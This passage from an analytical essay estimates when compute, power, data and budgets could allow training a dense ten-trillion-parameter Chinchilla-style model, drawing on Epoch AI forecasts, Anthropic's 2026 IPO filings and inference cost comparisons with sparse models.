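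| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 8 times |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 5 times |
| Delays between sequential steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | 230 times |

The low end of every estimate is high enough for a 10T Chinchilla, except for the single-campus estimate of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which starts slightly below what the model needs.

Most of Epoch AI's assumptions have held up so far. It expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle had passed 1 gigawatt by November 2026. It expected labs to move to 8-bit training by 2030, and many had done so by 2025. It also assumed that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100% annually and that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the last, so the computing power sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The measured growth since 2024 is 2.5-fold a year.

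Epoch AI's assumption that the leading company would use about 80% of its computing power for one large run looks less realistic. The LessWrong member assumed about a third, which seems more likely when companies are short of chips to serve their users. That share would reduce the central estimate for chips from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still 30 times what the 10T Chinchilla needs. It would reduce the low end for power to about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly too little for the model.

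The data estimate is the hardest to check. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected training computation to grow fourfold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text should then double each year, reaching 60 trillion tokens in 2026. MAI-Base-2's training set is close to that, at 50 trillion tokens. But the upper half of Epoch AI's range depends on using hundreds of trillions of tokens of images and video in place of text, which no lab has shown it can do.

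### When training runs might reach this size

Training a 10T Chinchilla would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 26 times as much computation as the largest known run, that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a run would reach that size in about two years, around July 2027.

There are reasons to expect a later date. On this trend, the largest run should have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but nobody has publicly identified one close to that size. Either labs are keeping such runs secret or growth has slowed. Part of the past growth also came from training runs getting longer, which Epoch AI estimates they did 1.4-fold a year. If they stop lengthening at around nine months, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

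| Starting point | Yearly growth | Date of a run with 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5-fold | Mid-2027 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.6-fold, if runs stop getting longer | Early 2028 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2.5-fold, the growth in computing power sold | Early 2029 |
| LessWrong estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, mid-2026 | 5-fold | Late 2027 |
| Spud, from Suleyman's statement, mid-2026 | 5-fold | Mid-2029 |

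Construction plans are consistent with the earlier dates in the table. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If Meta's Hyperion data centre opens on schedule and Meta uses the whole site for one run, Meta could finish training a 10T Chinchilla-style model in 16-bit arithmetic by about April 2028.

All these dates depend on companies continuing to spend more. If training budgets stopped growing, the computation used in training could increase only as fast as chips became cheaper. At 49% a year, it would not grow from Grok 4's level to the amount needed for a 10T Chinchilla until late 2033, after the ten years in the 2022 verdict.

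## Who could pay, and whether it would be worth it

Renting chips for the final run of a 10T Chinchilla would have cost about $27 billion in late 2026, and buying a cluster that could finish in 180 days would have cost about $75 billion. No AI company had spent close to that much on one model in 2022, and forecasters disagreed about how long training budgets could keep growing.

### What forecasters expected

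*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for CSET, argued that the growth in training computation could not last. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as a famous model of 2012. OpenAI had estimated that training computation was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser compared the cost of continuing this trend with the size of the US economy and found that it would become unsustainable before 2030, even if the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years.

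If the cost of training had started at about $2 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and grown 11.5-fold every year, it would have passed $27 billion in spring 2024 and would pass US GDP, about $23 trillion, around the start of 2027. Lohn and Musser were right that this would not happen, and growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year. But a company can still afford a 10T Chinchilla with slower growth, just at a later date.

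Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs found slower growth in dollars, about threefold (0.49 orders of magnitude) a year. At that rate, budgets would grow from Minerva's $3.27 million in mid-2022 to $17 billion, the 10T Chinchilla's cost by the same method, in early 2030. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate gives dates from early 2029 to mid-2032. A simple extension of the trend therefore gives a large enough budget within the ten years, even with no fall in the price of computation.

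The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) forecast that effective compute could reach about a million times that of GPT-4, and that companies the size of today's largest technology firms could pay for this without government help.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave some of the most specific forecasts. In April 2024 he put the cost of current models at about $100 million and expected it to reach up to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, according to The Decoder. Two months later he spoke of $10 billion or even $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. By November he was giving separate forecasts for models and training clusters. He thought a single model might cost more than $10 billion in 2026 and that companies would want to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, according to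 the Marketing AI Institute.

His forecast for clusters has held up better than his forecast for runs. At about $81,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the equipment in Colossus 2 is worth roughly $37–53 billion, depending on how many chips it holds. But renting the chips for the largest known run, Grok 4's, would cost only about $1 billion at late-2026 prices. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026 was less than $10 billion, according to its own accounts, which is further evidence against his forecast for runs. A secret run elsewhere could have cost more, but there is no public evidence of one.

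### When training budgets would be large enough

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Counting only depreciation and electricity, the 10T Chinchilla would cost $12.6 billion, 315 times as much as GPT-4. If costs kept rising at that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023, leading models would cost that much to train after 4.6 years, by October 2027.

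Starting from Grok 4 gives a slightly later date. At the same price per operation, its final run would have cost about $485 million, one twenty-sixth the cost of the 10T Chinchilla. If budgets grew 3.5-fold a year from July 2025, they would be large enough in February 2028. If they only doubled each year, that would happen in early 2030. Reaching the required budget by January 2032 would take growth of 65% a year, or less if chips became cheaper.

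The largest technology companies could already pay for the hardware. Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion is two and a half times the $75 billion cost of the 180-day cluster. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 public share offering. The 930,000 chips alone, at $40,000 each, would cost $37 billion, about a month of Nvidia's sales at the late-2026 rate. A buyer would have to outbid other customers to get that many chips at once, but spending this much is no longer unusual in the industry.

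### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is a more useful test than Microsoft because almost all of its money comes from AI models and the investors who believe in them. On 26 October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

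It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, mostly because of an accounting effect. Anthropic had raised money with notes and agreements that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did these claims on it, and Anthropic had to record the $72.4 billion increase as an expense, though it paid out no cash. After capital spending, the business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

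The October filing left blank the total Anthropic had promised to spend on future computing, so reporters worked it out from the separate agreements and got different answers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave the lowest total. Tully added up seven contracts and got $630 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

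Anthropic disclosed the missing figure on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, including agreements signed since the end of September. A second amendment on 10 November raised this to $900.9 billion. That is the best figure, but the payments run until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the year after 30 September 2026 at $70.7 billion and the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion.

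The table compares these sums with the $27 billion rent for the 10T Chinchilla's final run.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | The $27 billion run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure expense, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 302% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 159% |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 38% |
| Money raised by selling shares to the public in November 2026 | $81.3 billion | 33% |
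| Cash and short-term investments before the share sale | $122 billion | 22% |
| Commitments due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | 6% |

The cash figure is Tully's. Mowshowitz gives $131 billion, but either amount would pay for the run more than four times over. The run would cost three times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, but only a little over a third of what it has already agreed to pay for the following year. Anthropic could therefore afford the final run by late 2026 if it were willing to neglect much of its other work. This is a very recent change, since its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion.

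### The risk that the money runs out

Anthropic cannot simply redirect its cash to one enormous model. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Tully estimates that 70% of the $630 billion in the seven contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

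Amodei has pointed out that a company has to reserve a data centre one or two years before it knows how much revenue it will have. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer that if his company bought $1 trillion of computing for 2027 and its revenue was only $800 billion, there would be "no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He has also said that Anthropic plans around a poor outcome, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. A company that plans this way would want to be able to afford a 10T Chinchilla even if its revenue grew less than expected.

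Outside investors have taken most of the risk so far. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had most of it. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports that the company then sold 980 million shares in November at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first proposed, and raised a record amount for an IPO.

It did so while investors were selling other AI shares. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell more than 30% in October, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the sale price on a day when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in a leading AI company in a bad market. The fall in chip-rental companies' shares could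 matter more for a 10T run, because companies like these borrow to build clusters, and lenders may charge them more or refuse to lend.

A longer slump would probably delay the run by years. A lab that could no longer raise money would have to fund training from revenue, and it would surely spend that revenue first on keeping its customers.

Even a rich lab spends most of its computing budget on things other than the final training runs of the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research. Most of the research spending went to experiments and unreleased models.

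Whether a lab can afford the run depends a great deal on how much other spending it would have to give up. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. A third of that, $35 billion, would pay for one final run of the 10T Chinchilla at late-2026 rents. A tenth, $10.6 billion, would be enough only if rents fell by 60%. That would happen by spring 2029 if rents followed the 49% yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar, but it would take until mid-2034 at the 13% yearly improvement that renters got between early 2023 and late 2026.

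Anthropic would have had to give up a lot to train the model in 2026. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it needed $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. By Tully's figures, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of computing in the second quarter. If enough customers were waiting, using $27 billion of computing to serve them rather than to train the model would bring in about $56 billion.

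### What a dense model costs to use

Once a lab had trained a 10T Chinchilla, running it would take about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. All of a dense model's parameters are active, so that comes to 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per token. This is nearly eight times the 2.6 × 10¹² needed by a sparse model with ten trillion parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active, and 125 times what MAI-Base-2 needs.

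At the rent and utilisation assumed for training, a million tokens from the dense model would cost $41 in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with $5.30 for the sparse one. Using 4-bit arithmetic could cut both prices to about a quarter, but generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, which would raise both prices.

The comparison also depends on how many people use the model at once. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, either model takes up about 5 terabytes, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs about 9 milliseconds to read that much from memory. In that time, at peak 4-bit speed, the chips can do the arithmetic for about 280 tokens of the dense model or 2,100 tokens of the sparse one. With only 100 users, each waiting for one token, the chips spend most of their time reading memory whichever model they run, so the two cost about the same. With 2,000 users, the sparse model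 can serve everyone in those 9 milliseconds, but the dense one needs more than seven times as long. A popular service would therefore pay nearly eight times as much to run the dense model.

### Smaller models trained for longer

The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of using the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), at the AI company MosaicML, added that cost in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They looked for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that reach a chosen loss with the least total computation:

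total = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

The cost of running a model depends on its size, not on how much text it was trained on. Extra training text is therefore a one-time expense, while extra parameters make every token more expensive to process. The more people use a model, the better it is to make it smaller and train it for longer. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and quality kept improving up to that ratio.

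The corrected loss formula lets us apply their argument to the 10T Chinchilla. Every model in the table has a predicted loss of 1.84.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | FLOP per token in use | Cheaper overall than the 10T model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹³ | – |
| 7 trillion | 349 trillion | 1.47 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 280 trillion tokens |
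| 5 trillion | 652 trillion | 1.95 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 660 trillion tokens |

The five-trillion-parameter model, for example, takes an extra 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train but saves 10¹³ FLOP on each token it processes, so the savings offset the extra training after 6.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens. That is not much text for a large company. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, about twice that number, though much of it went through far smaller models.

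The difficulty with this plan is finding enough text. A lab could struggle to find even 216 trillion good tokens, let alone 652 trillion. Parameters can partly make up for missing data, so a shortage of text is one of the few good reasons to prefer the larger model. The shortage doesn't by itself justify making all the extra parameters active on every token.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI has already tried selling a model that was unusually large for its time. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o, its standard model, cost $2.50 and $10. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-4.5 giant and expensive, and said the company had run out of chips and couldn't offer it to everyone at once.

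Many users liked GPT-4.5's writing, but it was worse at mathematics and programming than much cheaper reasoning models. In April OpenAI told developers to move to GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better at many tasks and far cheaper. In July, less than five months after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service and kept it only for some ChatGPT subscribers.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 at $1.25 and $10. OpenAI has not published the training computation of either model, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Its explanation was that reinforcement learning had become a better use of money than pretraining. In 2024 labs were spending so little on reinforcement learning that they could increase that spending tenfold without adding much to the total cost, and OpenAI did this between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3. The same training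 would have been slower and more expensive on a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI was in a hurry to stay ahead of its rivals, so it gave a smaller model as much of the new training as it could.

This is fairly strong evidence that a bigger model was not the best use of money in 2025, but weaker evidence about 2028. A small expense becomes a large one after only a few tenfold increases, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs after GPT-5. The rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 fits that prediction.

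### The case for training it

An advocate of training the 10T Chinchilla could argue that lower loss is worth paying for because it improves everything the lab does afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Nobody can rule out that a model this far beyond earlier ones would do something valuable that no formula predicts.

The cost of serving the 10T Chinchilla matters less if the lab never sells access to it. The lab could instead use it for distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model to imitate a large model's text or its probabilities for each next token. Generating ten trillion tokens for this purpose would take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.5% of the large model's training computation, and cost about $0.4 billion or perhaps a few times that. The lab could then sell the small model to millions of people and spread the $27 billion training cost over all its products. In 2025, Meta trained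 its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the output of Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training itself.

A company might also pay for a lead over its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI speed up its own development, with a warning that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails at this. On that view, a model a few months ahead could help build the next one, and a lab would compare the $27 billion cost with the value of its whole business. Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, and the run would cost little more than 1% of that.

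### The case against

All three are reasons to train a better model, but a dense 10T Chinchilla is an expensive way to get one. Sparse models reach the same loss with about a third to a sixth of the computation, which would cut the rent from $27 billion to $4.5–9 billion. Even if the sparse run used its chips only half as efficiently, as MAI-Base-2's did, it would cost $9–18 billion. The sparse model would also be much cheaper to use. A teacher doesn't have to be dense either, since Behemoth was sparse, with 288 billion active parameters.

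Dense models may have some advantage that loss does not measure, for instance on problems that need many parameters at once. A few researchers suspect this, but the leading labs, which have much better evidence than anyone outside, have chosen sparse models.

Returns also diminish as a dense model grows. CSET forecast in 2023 that larger investments would keep improving models but with sharply diminishing returns. A dense run with a tenth of the computation would cost $2.7 billion, and by the corrected loss formula its loss would be only 0.013 higher than the 10T Chinchilla's, which is half the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. A lab could instead spend the other $24 billion on several smaller runs, on reinforcement learning, or on experiments that make the next run more efficient.

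Suppose each dollar of new revenue leaves 52 cents after computing costs, as Anthropic's second-quarter ratio implies. A $27 billion dense run would then need $52 billion of extra revenue to pay for itself, about three-quarters of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. A $9 billion sparse run would need $17 billion. The dense model would actually need more than $52 billion because it costs more to serve, unless the lab used it only to train other models. Labs also replace their best models within months, so the lab would have little time to earn the money back.

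A lead would not last long either. CNAS expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also expected the models' abilities to spread quickly, because better algorithms and hardware soon make the previous generation cheap to train. If the computation needed for a given loss keeps halving every 8 to 13 months, a rival that started two years later could match the 10T Chinchilla with roughly an eighth to a quarter of its computation.

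A well-funded lab in 2028 would therefore have good reasons to do a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but hardly any reason to train a dense model. It might do so if it had plenty of chips but too little memory for a sparse model of equal quality, which would need more total parameters. Modern racks have so much memory that this is unlikely to be a common problem. A lab might also train a dense model to test whether the Chinchilla rule holds at ten trillion parameters. The result would be interesting, but $27 billion is a lot to spend on a research project.

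### Limits that the labs set themselves

Companies could also decide not to make a run they can afford. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. This went slightly further than Mowshowitz expected, since he had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, but the delay is short compared with the years considered here. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity,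 which is calculated directly from the loss. Such a limit would especially restrict a 10T Chinchilla, because lower loss is nearly all that the extra computation achieves. Kaplan objected that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. By early December the labs had not agreed on any limit, so the proposal did not yet prevent anyone from training a model of this size.
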